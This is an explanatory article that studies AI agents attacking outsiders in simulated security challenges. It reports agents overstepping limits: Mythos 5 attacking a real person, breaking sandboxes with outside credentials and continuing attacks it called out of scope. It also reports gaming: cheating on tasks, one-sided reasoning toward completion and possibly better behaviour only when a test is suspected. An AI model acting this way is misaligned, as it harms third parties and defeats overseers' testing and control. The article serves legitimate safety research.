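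Järviniemi and colleagues suspect motivated reasoning, in which the model's conclusions depend partly on whether they would let it finish the task, because the errors are one-sided and a merely confused agent should sometimes err in the other direction. Lack of ability doesn't explain the errors well, since Mythos 5 made more of them than less capable Anthropic models. Its answers to later questions are indirect evidence about its reasoning during the attack. The researchers found similar errors in its reasoning before it gave those answers, but describe that analysis as preliminary.

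### Different trends at two developers

Järviniemi and colleagues also gave eight models 100 simulated security challenges, each starting with a record of failed attempts. They measured how often a model reached the last stage of an attack on an outsider and examined why it stopped in the other runs.

| Developer | Model | Reached the last stage | Main stated reason for stopping earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
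| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |

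The rate rose with capability across the three OpenAI models, and from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5. GPT-5.5's score of zero is not good evidence of restraint, because it mostly stopped when it ran into practical difficulties. A more skilled model with the same disposition might have gone further. Opus 4.8 often ran out of space for its long reasoning before the test ended, so its 8% rate may be too low.

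Among Anthropic's models, the rate then fell almost to zero. Anthropic found a similar fall when it tested models in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep an agent away from other systems. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). The difference between the last two figures is too small to matter.

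Mythos 5.2 was also better at finding software bugs, so the low rate probably isn't due to a lack of skill. If the figures reflect how the models behave in real use, training has made them overstep less without making them weaker, and a more capable agent need not be more willing to break rules. The figures don't show which part of the training was responsible, because the models differ in many ways.

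The size of the improvement depends heavily on the test. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30% of runs in Anthropic's own simulations, down from roughly 80% for its predecessor. AISI's simulations showed a drop from 60% to 0.3%, though the two tests counted different things. A reader who saw only AISI's figures might think Anthropic had solved the problem.

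### When a model suspects a test

Newer models might also behave better because they more often recognise that they are being tested. In AISI's simulations, Mythos 5 considered this possibility in only 2% of runs. The later Anthropic models did so much more often, and Mythos 5.2 says it suspects a test more often than other recent Claude models do. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or from awareness of being tested. Järviniemi and colleagues say they cannot confidently attribute it to training.

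Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never oversteps in those. In the remaining 10%, it oversteps 31% of the time. Its overall rate is

0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.31 = 0.031,

or 3.1%. A model that oversteps in 3.1% of runs whatever it suspects would get the same score. In real work, where there might be little reason to suspect a test, the first model could overstep ten times as often as the second. These are invented rates, and nobody has shown that Mythos 5.2 behaves like the first model.

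Comparing runs in which the model says it suspects a test with runs in which it doesn't would help only partly. A model may suspect a test without saying so, and scenarios that seem artificial may differ in other ways from those that seem real.

Suspecting a simulation can also make a model overstep more often. A model that thinks its moral conduct is being tested has a reason to behave well, but if it thinks its targets are imaginary, it may see no harm in attacking them. In 89% of AISI's runs, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated that the results of its actions were fabricated. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) found that it overstepped more often than the two earlier OpenAI models, but some of that increase could be because it is better at spotting a simulation. Its attacks were still outside the scope of the task. A model's statement that nothing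 is real is also poor reassurance, since Mythos 5 attacked a real person while describing that person as simulated.

### Mistake, habit or overriding goal

The explanation that the model misunderstood what was allowed is most plausible for four earlier incidents, which *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reviews. The prompts told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up connected it to the real internet. Claude gained access to outside systems that it had been given reason to think were part of the exercise. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incident as severe. Most of those transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity for anything similar, so they cannot be used to estimate how often models act this way when they have the opportunity.

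This explanation is weaker in other cases. Models broke explicit instructions in *ImpossibleBench*. In the re-created AISI incident, Mythos 5 could describe an attack as out of scope and still continue it. A mistake may have contributed to the original incident, but the one-sided reasoning suggests that something inclined the model toward that particular mistake.

Training that rewards completion could teach agents to justify breaking rules. Imagine 100 training runs in which an agent meets an obstacle. In 70 it stops and gets no reward. In the other 30 it uses a bad argument to conclude that a forbidden shortcut is acceptable, and in 20 of those it finishes and gets a reward. Training then strengthens whatever led to the 20 successes, including the bad argument. Finishing is a proxy goal here, like running to the right in CoinRun, because finishing most training tasks means doing them properly.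 Järviniemi and colleagues propose a similar mechanism, but they had no access to details of Anthropic's training and call their evidence relatively indirect.

The models' behaviour fits this account fairly well. GPT-5 cheated much less once asking for help counted as a way to end the task, as one might expect if it had a habit of reaching some accepted ending. The low cheating rates of later Claude models also make sense if developers started rewarding agents for stopping. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same tasks, reward only some copies for stopping when a task is impossible, and measure how often each copy broke the rules in runs where it voiced no suspicion of being tested.

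The remaining possibility is that the assigned task overrides everything else in the model's decisions. Mythos 5 came closest to this when it ignored 16 facts about its victim, and in the three runs where it ignored a prohibition as well. But an agent that gave weight only to the task would not have stopped in the other 22 runs, unless it treated the prohibition as part of the task. Mythos 5 seems instead to have given some weight to the prohibition and far too little to the victim's interests. If so, greater skill would make it more dangerous wherever nobody had written a prohibition.
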